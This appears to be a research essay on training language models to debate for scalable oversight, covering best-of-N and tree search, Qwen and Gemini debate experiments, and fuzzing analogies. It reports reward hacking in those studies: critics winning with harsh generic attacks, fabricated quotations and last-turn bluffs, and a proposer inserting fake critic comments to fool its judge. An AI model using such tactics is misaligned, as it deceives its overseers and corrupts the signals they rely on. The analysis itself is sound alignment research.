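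The proposer's search makes these gaps worse because it selects solutions whose flaws the critic happened to miss. Suppose 40 of the 50 solutions share the bug from the earlier example and ten are correct, with the same scores as before. If p = 0.01, about 16 of the 40 broken solutions have a critique in their pool that mentions the library version. The other 24 keep their high value, and a best-of-10 proposer picks one of them nearly every time, so it is correct in well under 1% of cases. If p = 0.1, nearly every pool contains the refutation and the proposer is correct about 86% of the time. Optimising the critic at p = 0.01 would therefore show almost no gain in accuracy, even though it found the refutation about 16 times. Testing each strong critique against every solution with the same flaw would fix this particular problem with little extra work, since the critique already exists.

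Larger pools soon become expensive. In the worked example, it took about 30,000 critiques per solution to be fairly sure of seeing a 1-in-10,000 refutation, or 1.5 million for 50 solutions. At Arcadia Alignment's average price per call, that is roughly $14,000 per question before any rebuttals.

Reinforcement learning can reach outputs whose starting probability is close to zero, because each update changes what the model samples next. In an idealised version, a critic learns to imitate its own best-of-8 choices exactly, draws eight critiques from the new policy, and repeats this. Starting at p = 0.0001, the probability of the refutation rises to 0.0008, then 0.006, 0.05, 0.34 and 0.96. These five rounds of eight draws reach the same probability as one search with n = 8⁵, or 32,768. In practice the first round is the hard one, because almost every group of eight lacks the refutation and gives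 the critic nothing to imitate. Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles show that such a rise can still happen.

This casts doubt on Arcadia Alignment's assumption that a method must show gains under best-of-N to work in training. The assumption is reasonable for the proposer, whose correct solutions were already common enough to select. But training might help the critic in cases where the refutation is too rare to appear among the N samples and best-of-N therefore shows no gain. Comparing trained critics with fixed ones, as was done with Gemini debaters, tests this directly.

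Arcadia Alignment justifies using best-of-N as a proxy for reinforcement learning partly by citing Gao and colleagues, who found that accuracy follows a similar curve against win rate under both methods, except that reinforcement learning goes further along it. The team therefore trusts the slope of its curves more than their height, and acknowledges that the comparison is less straightforward with two players. Best-of-N also treats each question separately, so it can't show a critic learning from easy pull requests to check library versions, or a proposer learning one phrase that fools the judge on every question.

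In a safety case, a best-of-N search can support a claim about refutations that the model writes a few percent of the time. It provides no evidence about refutations that the model almost never writes, and a larger search with the same judge doesn't either if the judge rejects them.

### Tree search

Best-of-N compares finished critiques. Tree search also chooses between partial ones, so it can spend more of its samples on promising openings. The difference is large when a refutation takes several turns. A critic sampling whole debates completes the three-turn refutation from the worked example about once in 8,000 attempts. If it could recognise the right move at each turn as soon as it wrote it, it would need only about 20 attempts per turn, or 60 in all.

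That saving depends on a score for unfinished debates. Asking which version the documentation covers may not change the judge's opinion until the answer turns out to matter, in which case a tree search guided by that opinion would not favor continuing from the question. Irving and colleagues' image debates avoided this problem because their search could play each short game to the end and get a verdict. In Go, KataGo's network scored unfinished positions, and its error about cyclic groups misled even very large searches.

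Arcadia Alignment considered Monte Carlo tree search, the usual method in Go programs, which returns more often to branches that have scored well. It would cost less than building the full tree, whose size multiplies with each round. Adding another round to the full tree, with 20 replies to each rebuttal, would take more than a million calls, or about $10,000 per question at the same average price. But tree search chooses where to sample based on how hard each player is set to search, so the team would have to rerun it to change those settings.

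The same model would also have to generate every branch. A tree search can assemble a refutation from steps that are each fairly likely, even if the whole sequence is rare, but it can't choose a step that the model never generates. Debate has no list of legal moves, so a search meant to go beyond the model's usual output needs suggestions from another source, such as another developer's model or a person who knows how the production system works.

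## Qwen debaters trained on competition mathematics

Unlike a best-of-N search, training experiments can reveal habits that a critic picks up across many questions. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first gain in judge accuracy from training language models to debate. Copies of a Llama model with eight billion parameters argued about short stories before a judge that saw only the passages they quoted. Training the debaters made the judge about 4 percentage points more accurate.

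### Preference training on sampled speeches

Arnesen and colleagues assigned one debater to defend the right answer and the other to defend the most tempting wrong one. Each gave an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech that could respond to it. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had fine-tuned on human verdicts. Each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in that debater's side.

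The debaters first learned from transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4. They then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better of two outputs more probable relative to the other. For each side of a question, the model wrote two openings and then two second speeches for each opening. An opening's score was the judge's average confidence over the debates that continued from it. Comparing two openings by how their continuations scored partly solves the problem of one verdict covering several turns.

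The method can only reinforce arguments that appear in the few speeches sampled. If a debater writes the decisive rebuttal in 1% of its second speeches, all four sampled second speeches will lack it 96% of the time. DPO still trains the model towards the more persuasive speech in each pair, even when both lack that rebuttal. Starting from human transcripts may have helped by making some good arguments less rare.

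Training raised the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves from 31% to 67%, and the final debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. But the judge seems to have gained little from their replies to each other:

| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model's case for an assigned answer | 68% |
| Separate cases for both answers, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
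| Both cases together, each written without seeing the other | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Judges were also just as accurate after single-round debates, in which debaters could not reply to each other. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that refutation affected the verdicts. Their result supports training debaters to present evidence, but it is weak evidence that trained debaters learn to find refutations. It also can't show whether training makes a model choose true answers, because the debaters did not choose their answers.

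In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) also tested prover-estimator debate, using small Llama models and the same kind of reading questions. The prover splits a claim into smaller ones, the estimator gives each a probability, and the prover earns reward for finding claims that the estimator has misjudged. After training, the prover was almost identical to the base model and its reward was still mostly negative. Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives at equilibrium don't guarantee that training can reach it. They call the problem structural, but their main run used a one-billion-parameter model, three debates per question and at most 20 updates to the prover, which is too little training to tell a structural problem from a slow start.

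### Better proposals, worse verdicts

In 2026, a research team trained debaters that chose their own answers. In their protocol, propose-critique-decide, the proposer solves a problem, the critic critiques the solution, and the judge decides whether it is valid. A longer version adds a reply from the proposer and a final statement from the critic. Both debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, in the first set of runs and the Qwen model in the second.

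The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Each training step ran eight debates on each of 64 problems, 512 in total, and cost about $2.50. The researchers compared debate with two ways of training a proposer without a critic. One rewarded the proposer for correct answers, which they expected to set a ceiling. The other, consultancy, rewarded it for convincing the judge, which they expected to set a floor. The debate runs used the known answers only to measure progress.

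Proposer accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate did better than consultancy and worse than training on correct answers. With the Qwen judge, the four methods gave similar results. This judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic had little to add.

However, in the longer debates with the Llama judge, agreement between the verdicts and the known answers fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge's verdicts worsened in the same way, but more slowly and by less. The transcripts showed that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer debates it also learned to agree with the proposer at first and attack only in its final statement, when the proposer had no turn left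 to reply.

The proposer could still improve because its training depends on comparisons. Let c be the chance that the judge accepts a correct solution and w the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If a share A of the solutions are correct, then

$$\text{reward for being correct}=c-w,\qquad \text{judge agreement}=Ac+(1-A)(1-w)$$

Suppose 80% of the proposer's solutions are correct (A), and the critic's harsh attacks cut the rate at which correct solutions win (c) from 0.9 to 0.2 and the rate at which wrong ones win (w) from 0.4 to 0.05. The judge's agreement with the ground truth falls from 84% to 35%. Correct solutions still win more often than wrong ones, though the gap shrinks from 50 points to 15, so the proposer still learns to be correct, but from a weaker signal. The researchers suggest that this might be acceptable if a developer cares only about the proposals, since users never see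 the rest of the debate. But if the attacks drove both c and w to zero, correct and wrong solutions would earn the same reward and the proposer would learn nothing from the verdicts.

The lie usually loses here, unlike in the pull-request example, where it wins because the critic has no good reply. But the truth usually loses too, and no one has identified what is wrong with the lie. The critic's win rate rises throughout, which looks like progress.

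### Why the generic attack crowds out the specific flaw

The researchers attribute the harsh critiques to two features of the protocol. The critic earns reward only when the judge rejects the solution, with no reward for honesty, and it always has the last word. The first feature also changes what is worth searching for. Suppose a careful critic, which looks for an actual error, wins 90% of debates about wrong solutions and 10% of debates about correct ones. A generic attack wins 50% and 30%. The overall win rates are

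$$\text{careful}=0.9(1-A)+0.1A,\qquad \text{generic}=0.5(1-A)+0.3A$$

The careful critic and the generic one win equally often when two-thirds of the solutions are correct. If 80% are correct, the careful critic wins 26% of its debates and the generic one wins 34%. The critic therefore has more reason to stop looking for errors as the proposer improves, even though the generic attack is much worse at catching the errors that remain.

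A critic that could tell right solutions from wrong ones would do better still by looking for errors in the wrong ones and making generic attacks on the correct ones, which wins 42%. So finding a specific flaw still brings some reward, but the reward shrinks as the generic attack improves. In the one-logit model, a refutation that always wins and starts at p = 0.001 takes about 1,700 units of time to reach even odds if the critic's usual critique wins 40% of debates about wrong solutions. If the usual critique is a generic attack that wins 95% of them, it takes about 20,000.

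The critic also practices the generic attack far more, since it fits every solution. Each of the eight debates on a problem starts with a new solution, so the critic gets one attempt at each solution and can retry a mistake only if another solution repeats it. Training compares the eight critics even though they faced different solutions, and a critic that faced a wrong solution tends to score above average whatever it wrote. This noise averages out over many debates, but it makes a rare refutation harder to learn than an attack the critic makes constantly.

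The Qwen critic's harsh style resembles the "universal judge-hacking" that Arcadia Alignment thinks reinforcement learning might select for. The claim that this style displaced specific refutations is an inference, because the accuracy and agreement figures don't measure how many critiques identified a real error. Confirming it would require counting those critiques at several points in training.

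Training has produced similar shortcuts in models that write critiques outside debate. In *Critique to Verify* (2025), a verifier earned reward for classifying solutions as right or wrong. When the training data contained unequal numbers of each, the verifier quickly learned to call nearly everything wrong, and equal numbers fixed the problem. In *Critique-RL* (2025), the critic's reward depended on a second model's answers before and after that model read the critique, and the critic learned to advise against changing anything. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded critiques for resembling human ones. The model first learned to write too many, and under a revised reward it learned to repeat identical ones.

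Equal numbers of right and wrong solutions would help a debate critic less than they helped the verifier, which lost reward whenever it called a correct solution wrong. A debate critic loses no reward for attacking a correct solution if the judge believes the attack. In the example above, the careful critic would win 50% of debates on a balanced set and the generic critic 40%, but if the generic critic improved to 60% against both kinds of solution, it would again win more often. Balancing the set also requires knowing which solutions are correct.

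### Debaters that give the same answer

The researchers chose a protocol with one proposal because, when two debaters each proposed a solution, they often proposed essentially the same one. The debaters then agreed, if the rules allowed it, or argued about superficial details.

Training can also miss an error when both copies of the model give the same wrong answer. Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer to a problem 90% of the time and the correct answer 10% of the time. Both copies then give the wrong answer in 81% of debates, and only 18% of debates set the correct answer against the wrong one. If the model gives the wrong answer 99% of the time, those figures become 98% and 2%. When both copies defend the same wrong answer, one may still win, but its reward then depends on how it argued and not on whether the answer is correct. Disagreement probably becomes rarer as training proceeds,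 since reinforcement learning usually reduces the variety of a model's answers.

Arnesen and colleagues guaranteed a disagreement by assigning opposite answers, but this made one debater defend a false answer. The original design by Irving and colleagues never forces a debater to lie. Propose-critique-decide also guarantees a disagreement, but the critic has to attack correct solutions as well as wrong ones, and generic attacks are most useful against correct solutions. The critic that Elasky and colleagues tested could agree with a solution, which removes the reason to attack correct solutions but also weakens the search for flaws.

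### How much the runs can show

The published curves for the Qwen debaters come from one run of each method on one set of problems, and the researchers describe the results as an illustration. They saw consistent results in other runs but did not do a larger analysis. They spent more effort on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy, and they did not test whether telling the debaters in their prompts to seek the truth affected the results. They also had no run with a fixed critic, so the gain over consultancy may come from having any critic at all.

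The number of seeds matters because a model doesn't always find a judge's weakness. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models to get a judge to accept their answers to grade-school mathematics problems. There was no critic, and the judge had no reference answers. Zhou kept the models from reasoning at length, which held their accuracy at about 20%. After training, a Qwen model acting as its own judge accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy had not changed. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model and five seeds, the judge became much more lenient in only three of the five runs. If that ratio is typical, a developer who ran the experiment once would have a 40% chance of missing the problem.

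Zhou's judge accepted wrong answers, whereas the judge in the Qwen debates rejected correct ones. Zhou points out that the acceptance rate can exceed the accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so a proposer has less room to fool the judge as the proposer becomes more accurate. A critic has more room, because the judge can wrongly reject at most the share of answers that are correct. If the proposer is right 80% of the time, a critic can win up to 80% of debates by fooling the judge but at most 20% by finding errors.

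### Changing the rules

The researchers propose two changes to the protocol. The first would penalise the critic heavily when the proposer shows that a critique is spurious. This would discourage generic attacks, but someone has to decide whether the proposer is right. If the same judge decides, the critic may be able to persuade it again, and the proposer may learn to call every critique spurious. The second would have both debaters write their final statements at the same time, so that the critic couldn't save its attack for a turn that no one can answer. The critic would still earn reward for attacking correct solutions, though. The researchers don't know whether these changes would produce a robust protocol or whether each would expose a subtler failure. Another team limited the number of words that Gemini critics could use.

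A developer could also have the judge write its own answer before using the proposed one. When Zhou did this, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell from 72% to about 1%. This might have helped the Qwen judge, which was good at assessing the solutions before training but rejected more and more correct ones as the critic's attacks got harsher. But the method works only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming problems, Zhou found that it made a small judge with 1.7 billion parameters slightly worse, because most of the judge's own solutions were wrong. That limits the method's use in debate, which is meant for questions that the judge can't answer alone.

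In *RLAC*, a method for training a model on open-ended tasks, an external validator decides whether a criticism is right, rather than a judge. The critic has to name a specific way in which an answer fails, and the validator checks whether it does. On programming tasks the critic can propose a test case, so it gains nothing from harsh language. According to *RLAC* (2025), a generator trained with a critic that kept learning passed the tests on 93.3% of first attempts, compared with 92.1% for one trained with a fixed critic. The fixed critic's tests had narrowed to minor variations on earlier ones, and the generator learned to avoid them without fixing its bugs. The difference is small, but it gives some evidence that continuing to train the critic can help when a validator can check its criticisms. The researchers who trained the Qwen debaters want to use debate on open-ended research tasks,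 such as interpreting results or designing experiments, where a computer can test few of the objections.

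## Gemini debaters and true critiques the judge does not reward

When no program can check a criticism, a critic earns reward only if the judge believes it, and a judge may reject a true criticism. In August 2026, Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a study that trained Gemini models to debate mathematics problems. A small additional experiment compared two ways of rewarding a critic. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading a judge of the correct verdict.

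### The game and its reward

A single model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both proposer and critic. The problems resembled those of the AIME, with half used for training and half for validation. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with frozen weights. It solved 66.7% of the validation problems correctly on its own. The proposer started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it.

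In the baseline, the judge read the proposer's solution and ruled on it with no critic. In debate, it also read a short critique. A longer version added a final rebuttal from the proposer. The researchers also trained a proposer on the known answers, to estimate what a nearly perfect reward would achieve. Both debaters could reason privately before writing, and neither the judge nor the opponent saw that reasoning. The judge ruled on whether the final answer was correct, so a solution with faulty reasoning but a correct answer could still deserve to win.

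The judge voted eight times on each debate, and each debater's reward was its share of the votes. If the proposer won six votes, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Averaging the votes makes the reward less random. If each vote is a coin flip, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.5 with one vote and 0.18 with eight.

### Branching from a shared prefix

A debate has several turns but only one verdict, so Kenton and colleagues train one turn at a time. For each problem, they pick a turn at random. The model writes the earlier turns once, then writes several alternatives for the chosen turn and continues the debate from each one to a verdict. They update the model only on the alternatives, with the earlier turns as fixed context.

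When the chosen turn is the critique, several critiques are written for the same solution. This removes the noise in the Qwen runs that came from comparing critics of different solutions. The remaining noise comes from the judge's votes and any turns after the critique.

However, branching doesn't make a rare refutation more common. In the three-turn refutation from the worked example, the critic gets each turn right 5% of the time. If training branches at the last turn, only one prefix in 400 contains the first two steps. If it branches at the first turn, a good opening leads to a complete refutation only once in 400 continuations. Either way, training reinforces the turn as weakly, on average, as it did when it scored the whole debate, though the comparison is cleaner.

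### What changed under debate training

Peak accuracy on the validation problems was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with the judge alone (the baseline) and 77.3% with the known answers. Debate closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on known answers. The gain is small and comes from four debate runs, three baseline runs and one run with known answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had a higher peak than the baseline at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

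They consider the behavior after the peak more important. The baseline's accuracy fell as training continued, while the debaters' accuracy levelled off. A developer without known answers can't tell when the peak has passed, and so would stop training at the baseline's 72.6% only by luck.

The judge also held up better. The researchers measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that guesses:

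$$\text{MCC}=(c-w)\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{P(1-P)}}$$

A is the share of answers that are correct, P is the share of all answers the judge accepts, and c and w are again the chances that it accepts a correct answer and a wrong one. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 5 of the wrong ones. The judge's MCC is then 0.73. If the proposer learns to fool the judge, and it now accepts 74 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, the MCC falls to 0.34 while the proposer's win rate rises from 75% to 94%. In the real baseline, MCC fell steadily as reward rose, but with debate it stayed stable for much longer.

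The baseline proposer learned to impersonate the judge or the critic in its solutions. About 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 would be typed first after lunch. It then added fake comments from a critic who found no flaws, and the judge accepted the answer. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch or may receive it after typing some of the remaining letters. Pointing this out would have been enough to refute the solution, but the baseline had no critic.

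In debate, the late-stage proposer no longer did this, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic sometimes pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, and the judge found these critiques convincing. The critic also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles rarely won a majority of the eight votes, but two votes still gave a reward of 0.25. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, although its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions.

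Reinforcement learning also overrode a prompt that told the proposer to give wrong answers, bringing it back to about the same peak accuracy as before. A plausible reason is that the model still wrote some correct solutions and the judge rewarded them. But training did not correct a critic prompted to mislead a weakened judge. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge kept believing it.

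### When a rebuttal helps

The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, which left it little chance of solving the problems itself. This judge was most stable, and the proposer most accurate, in debate with a rebuttal, followed by debate without one and then the baseline. The weakened judge with a rebuttal produced nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge without one. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, a rebuttal gave no benefit.

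The rebuttal mattered because the critic had learned to bluff. When the proposer could not reply, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution or claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the weak judge was easily swayed. In one debate with a rebuttal, the critic asked the judge to look closely at a derivative that was correct. The proposer replied that the calculation was standard, and the judge ruled for the proposer. The rebuttals also became more aggressive during training, with capital letters and accusations against the critic.

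In the Qwen runs, where the critic had the final turn, longer debates made the judge's verdicts worse. In the Gemini debates, an extra turn helped, possibly because the proposer had the final turn. But the Gemini debaters also had harder problems, private reasoning and word limits, so the order of turns is only one possible cause.

### Both debaters stop improving

A steady win rate in self-play can mean that neither debater is changing or that both are improving at the same pace. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues used cross-play, pairing saved versions of each debater with opponents from 5% of the training run earlier and 5% later. Later proposers did better against the same critic until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against the same proposer until roughly 25%. Neither trend was consistent beyond those points, and the researchers saw no clear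 cycling. Accuracy levelled off at about the time the proposer stopped improving.

This is good evidence against rapid cycles like the one in the lying game, where the critic almost stopped checking within 40 updates. A slower cycle would be harder to detect because each comparison covers only 5% of the run. The win rates are also averages over all problems, so the critic could lose the ability to refute a lie that appears in 1% of problems without visibly changing them.

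Cross-play doesn't measure exploitability, because each debater plays neighbouring versions from its own run rather than a best response. A critic like the one in the one-logit model hardly improves for most of its training, so it would get almost identical results at neighbouring points in the run. Its win rates would look stable even though a critic that always wrote the refutation would beat the lie every time.

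### Spotting errors and convincing the judge

The critic's reward levelled off early, so the researchers checked whether it could do better. They froze the proposer and trained only the critic, using the known answers in two ways. One version of the critic judged the solution itself and earned reward when its verdict was correct. The other earned reward when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict after reading its critique, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

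The critic that gave its own verdict learned to classify solutions reasonably well, including on validation problems. The critic that had to convince the judge increased its reward slowly. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the model has the latent ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones and that getting the judge to agree is harder.

The rewards aren't directly comparable, because the same improvement in the critic earns less when it must pass through the judge. Let s be how often the critic argues for the right verdict, j how often the judge is right when it ignores the critic, and f how often the judge adopts the critic's view. If these are independent, the rewards are

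$$R_{\text{classify}}=s,\qquad R_{\text{convince}}=f\,s+(1-f)\,j$$

If the judge adopts the critic's view 20% of the time, a critic whose accuracy improves from 75% to 90% gains 15 points of reward for its own verdicts but only three for convincing the judge. The slow curve could therefore mean that the critic was steadily getting better at spotting errors, or that it did not learn to look for them because the reward was too weak. The researchers did not read the transcripts from this experiment in detail. Asking the second critic for its private verdict at several points in training would show which explanation is right.

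In the pull-request example, the debaters never find the refutation. Here they find true critiques, but the judge rejects them, so more sampling would only produce more rejected critiques.

However, the experiment doesn't fully separate the two failures. A classifier has only two possible verdicts, so it will often try the right one even if it is guessing. It can also privately work out the answer and see that the proposer's differs, without finding the step that went wrong. "I get 704" is true of the letters problem, but it gives a weak judge little to check. The critic may know that a solution is wrong and still never write the explanation that would persuade the judge.

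### A true critique that earns too few votes

Suppose a wrong solution has a clear refutation, and the critic writes it 30% of the time. Otherwise the critic writes a vague complaint, such as a request for more rigor. The judge sides with the critic in 10% of votes after reading the refutation and in 8% after reading the complaint. In this invented example, the refutation is easy to find, but it wins only two percentage points more of the votes than the complaint does.

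With eight votes per critique, the refutation receives no votes 43% of the time. If training compares one refutation with one complaint, the refutation scores higher 36% of the time, the complaint scores higher 26% of the time, and the rest are ties. The critic would need about 200 examples of each for a difference of two percentage points to be twice its standard error. If the judge accepted the refutation in 88% of votes, a single comparison would usually be enough.

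The one-logit model also shows how this failure combines with rarity. Its learning speed is proportional to the refutation's extra reward, so dividing the earlier times by that advantage gives the time until the critic writes the refutation half the time:

| How often the critic writes the refutation at first | Judge accepts it in 88% of votes | Judge accepts it in 10% of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 4.5 | 180 |
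| 0.1% of the time | 1,270 | 50,600 |

The table assumes exact gradients, so real training on noisy votes would be less reliable. Better exploration moves the critic from the bottom row to the top, and a better judge moves it from the right column to the left. Because the two problems multiply, fixing either one helps a critic that rarely produces the refutation and faces an unreceptive judge, but learning stays slow until both improve.

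If the critic finds something more persuasive than the truth, training starts to make the true refutation rarer instead of more common. This would happen if, for example, a bold, capitalised claim that the solution contains a fatal error won 15% of votes, because the refutation would then earn less than the claim. This isn't an exploration failure, since the critic wrote the refutation in almost a third of debates at the start of training.

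Another experiment in the study suggests why such claims have an advantage. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only 20% of the data, a proposer's reward from the judge carried over to new problems better than its reward for correct answers. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to each question. The same difference would favour a critic's loud accusations over its specific refutations, as seems to have happened in the Qwen runs.

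### Why the judge may not listen

Kenton and colleagues suggest that progress may be slow because the judge's votes are too noisy to give the critic a clear signal, or because the judge is too resistant to changing its initial judgment. They leave identifying the cause to future work.

The remedy depends on the explanation. If the votes are noisy, more of them would help. Using 32 votes instead of eight would halve the noise, so the critic in the example would need about 50 examples of each critique instead of 200. If the judge votes the same way whatever the critic writes, a hundred votes would be no more useful than one. A developer could tell the explanations apart by giving the judge several critiques of the same solution and checking whether the votes vary with the critique, vary at random or don't vary.

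A transcript from a run without a critic shows how erratic a single vote can be. The proposer had to find the smallest number whose square root through eighth root all round down to different values, none equal to the number itself. It answered 1024. The judge miscalculated the eighth root and stated that 1024 was the known correct answer, then corrected its calculation and found that the seventh and eighth roots both round down to 2. It correctly ruled against the proposer (the answer is 4096), but it would have voted the other way if it had stopped a few lines earlier.

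The rule that only the final answer counts may also make true critiques less effective. If a critic correctly shows that one step of a solution is unjustified, the final answer may still be right, so the judge has to work out the answer for itself before it can use the critique. Kenton and colleagues point out that this is much harder than checking one local error, and that it removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

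The judge's instructions could also contribute. In ordinary debates, they warn that the critic has been told to find flaws even in correct solutions. This is a sensible guard against bluffing, but it gives the judge a reason to discount an honest critic. If the judge kept this prompt in the critic experiment, it would have been told to distrust a critic whose reward depended on the truth.

Judges in other experiments have been quick to follow a critic. Elasky and colleagues varied the judge's size and prompt in one test, and debate scores changed by at most 0.014, while scores for an unopposed defence depended on the judge. Their critics could agree with a solution, and the judge could see their reasons for agreeing or disagreeing. Their hypothesis that debate helps when the critic classifies solutions better than the judge may therefore hold only if the judge also gives the critic's view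 enough weight. Too much weight would also do harm, because the judge would follow mistaken or dishonest critics.

### Word limits

The critic exploited the judge mainly by writing longer critiques, because the judge favored longer text. In preliminary runs without a length limit, its critiques grew much longer and it soon won on almost every problem. A critic that always wins gives the proposer the same reward for right and wrong answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy collapsed in those runs.

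The researchers then limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracted a penalty for every word over the limit. The penalty has to exceed the reward gained from the extra words. If another 100 words raised the critic's reward by 0.1, for example, the penalty would have to be more than 0.001 per word. The private reasoning had no limit, so the critic could still search for errors at length. Training went similarly under all three limits, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debates.

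A short critique can be enough to persuade the judge. In one debate, the problem asked for the minimum of an expression. The proposer answered about 15.86, having assumed that a certain sum could be as small as one necessary condition allowed. The critic replied in fewer than 100 words that no three real numbers reach that value, because the equation they would have to satisfy has only one real solution. The critic was correct, and the true minimum is about 15.97. The judge wrote several pages of algebra, much of it unproductive, before ruling for the critic.

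Other errors take longer to explain. If a refutation needs 300 words and the limit is 100, the critic cannot use it even if it knows it, and the lie goes unexposed just as it would if the critic had never thought of the refutation. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that the limits may block some substantive critiques and let subtle flaws through. The original design by Irving and colleagues also used short statements, but it gave debaters many turns to narrow the dispute to a small point. A protocol with one critique and at most one rebuttal gives them little room to do this.

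The critic also has the advantage of seeing the solution before it writes. Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider this partly desirable, because it forces the proposer to write solutions that withstand attack. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as hard as possible whether or not it is just. The deployed model gives only the proposer's first answer, so they don't mind if the critic lies, provided that the proposer learns to be correct. But the critic in their runs also used capital letters and demanded that the judge find a catastrophic flaw. They call this judge hacking and consider it one of the main unsolved problems.

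### Frozen and trained critics

In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues also tried debate with frozen critics. The proposers did about as well as the baseline with no critic, or worse, which the researchers take to mean that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments, where a prompted critic helped and optimising it added little.

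The amount of pressure on the proposer could account for the difference. Suppose that on one problem, 20% of the proposer's solutions are correct, 79% are wrong in a way the critic can expose, and 1% are wrong but contain a trick the critic cannot answer. Correct solutions win 70% of debates, exposed ones 10%, and those with the trick 95%. Only about one in ten groups of ten solutions contains the trick, so a best-of-10 proposer chooses a correct solution 81% of the time and the fixed critic looks very useful.

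Reinforcement learning against the same critic at first raises accuracy, from 20% to about 75% after six units of time with the natural policy gradient and a learning rate of 1. But the trick keeps becoming more common relative to correct solutions, and accuracy falls to 50% after 12 units and 12% after 20. A critic that was still training could learn to answer the trick once it became common. If that brought the trick's win rate below 70%, correct solutions would become the best choice again. Arcadia Alignment similarly suggests that optimising the critic may start to matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit a prompted one.

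On this account, training the critic helps because the critic keeps up with the proposer, not necessarily because it finds refutations that no prompted critic would write. The two studies also differed in other ways. In the best-of-N experiments, each solution's value came from 50 critiques, so one poor critique hardly mattered. A critic in training normally gets one attempt at each solution the proposer writes. Arcadia Alignment's critics were also told never to concede. The Gemini critic's usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and it often conceded early in training. With the same prompt, the frozen critics would have kept conceding throughout.

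The type of judge is a less likely explanation. Arcadia Alignment's main judge answered with a single word and no reasoning, but the team repeated its programming tests with a judge that, much like DeepMind's, reasoned and voted eight times. Optimising the critic still made little difference. The tasks may matter more, since a critic can show that a program is wrong by giving an input on which it fails, while a mathematical solution often has no such simple test.

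DeepMind's finding is also weak evidence on its own, because the researchers mention it in a single sentence and give no figures. They describe the frozen critics as models accessed through an API, so these may also have differed from the trained critic in ability and style. A fairer test would freeze the critic at several points in a successful run and train a new proposer against each version. If the new proposers did well at first and then declined, that would show that the critic's continued training prevents the decline. If they never improved on the baseline, something else would have to explain the finding.

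## Finding counterexamples in software fuzzing and theorem proving

Software testers look for rare inputs that break a program, and mathematicians look for examples that refute a conjecture. Both may search for years without finding one, just as a debate critic may miss the argument that exposes a lie. Unlike the critic, though, they can often use a computer to confirm exactly whether a counterexample is real.

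### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing tests software by running a program on many randomly altered inputs until one makes it fail. Random changes rarely trigger a failure that needs several conditions at once. Suppose a program crashes only on files that start with four particular bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, so a random file starts with those four about once in 4.3 billion tries. At 1,000 tries a second, finding one takes about 50 days on average.

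Coverage guidance lets a fuzzer build on partial progress. *Tumbling Down the Rabbit Hole* (2024) describes how American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a widely used fuzzer, does this. Before testing starts, AFL adds instructions to the program that record which parts of the code each run reaches. It then takes an input from a pool, alters it at random and runs the program on the result. If the run reaches code that no earlier run reached, AFL adds the altered input to the pool, even if nothing failed. It then repeats the process with another input from the pool.

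Suppose the program checks the four bytes in order and stops at the first wrong one. A fuzzer that changes one random byte of a four-byte file has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the first byte right. When it does, the program moves on to the second check, which is new code, so the fuzzer keeps the file and makes further changes to it. If it picks evenly among all the files it has kept, it needs about 10,000 tries to get all four bytes right, which takes ten seconds instead of 50 days.

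The saving disappears if the program compares all four bytes in a single step. No new code runs until all four are right, so coverage doesn't show the fuzzer when it has guessed some of them correctly. *Tumbling Down the Rabbit Hole* describes such equality checks as a known weakness of the method. A critic that gets one verdict for a three-turn refutation has a similar problem, because it gets no more reward for two good turns than for none.

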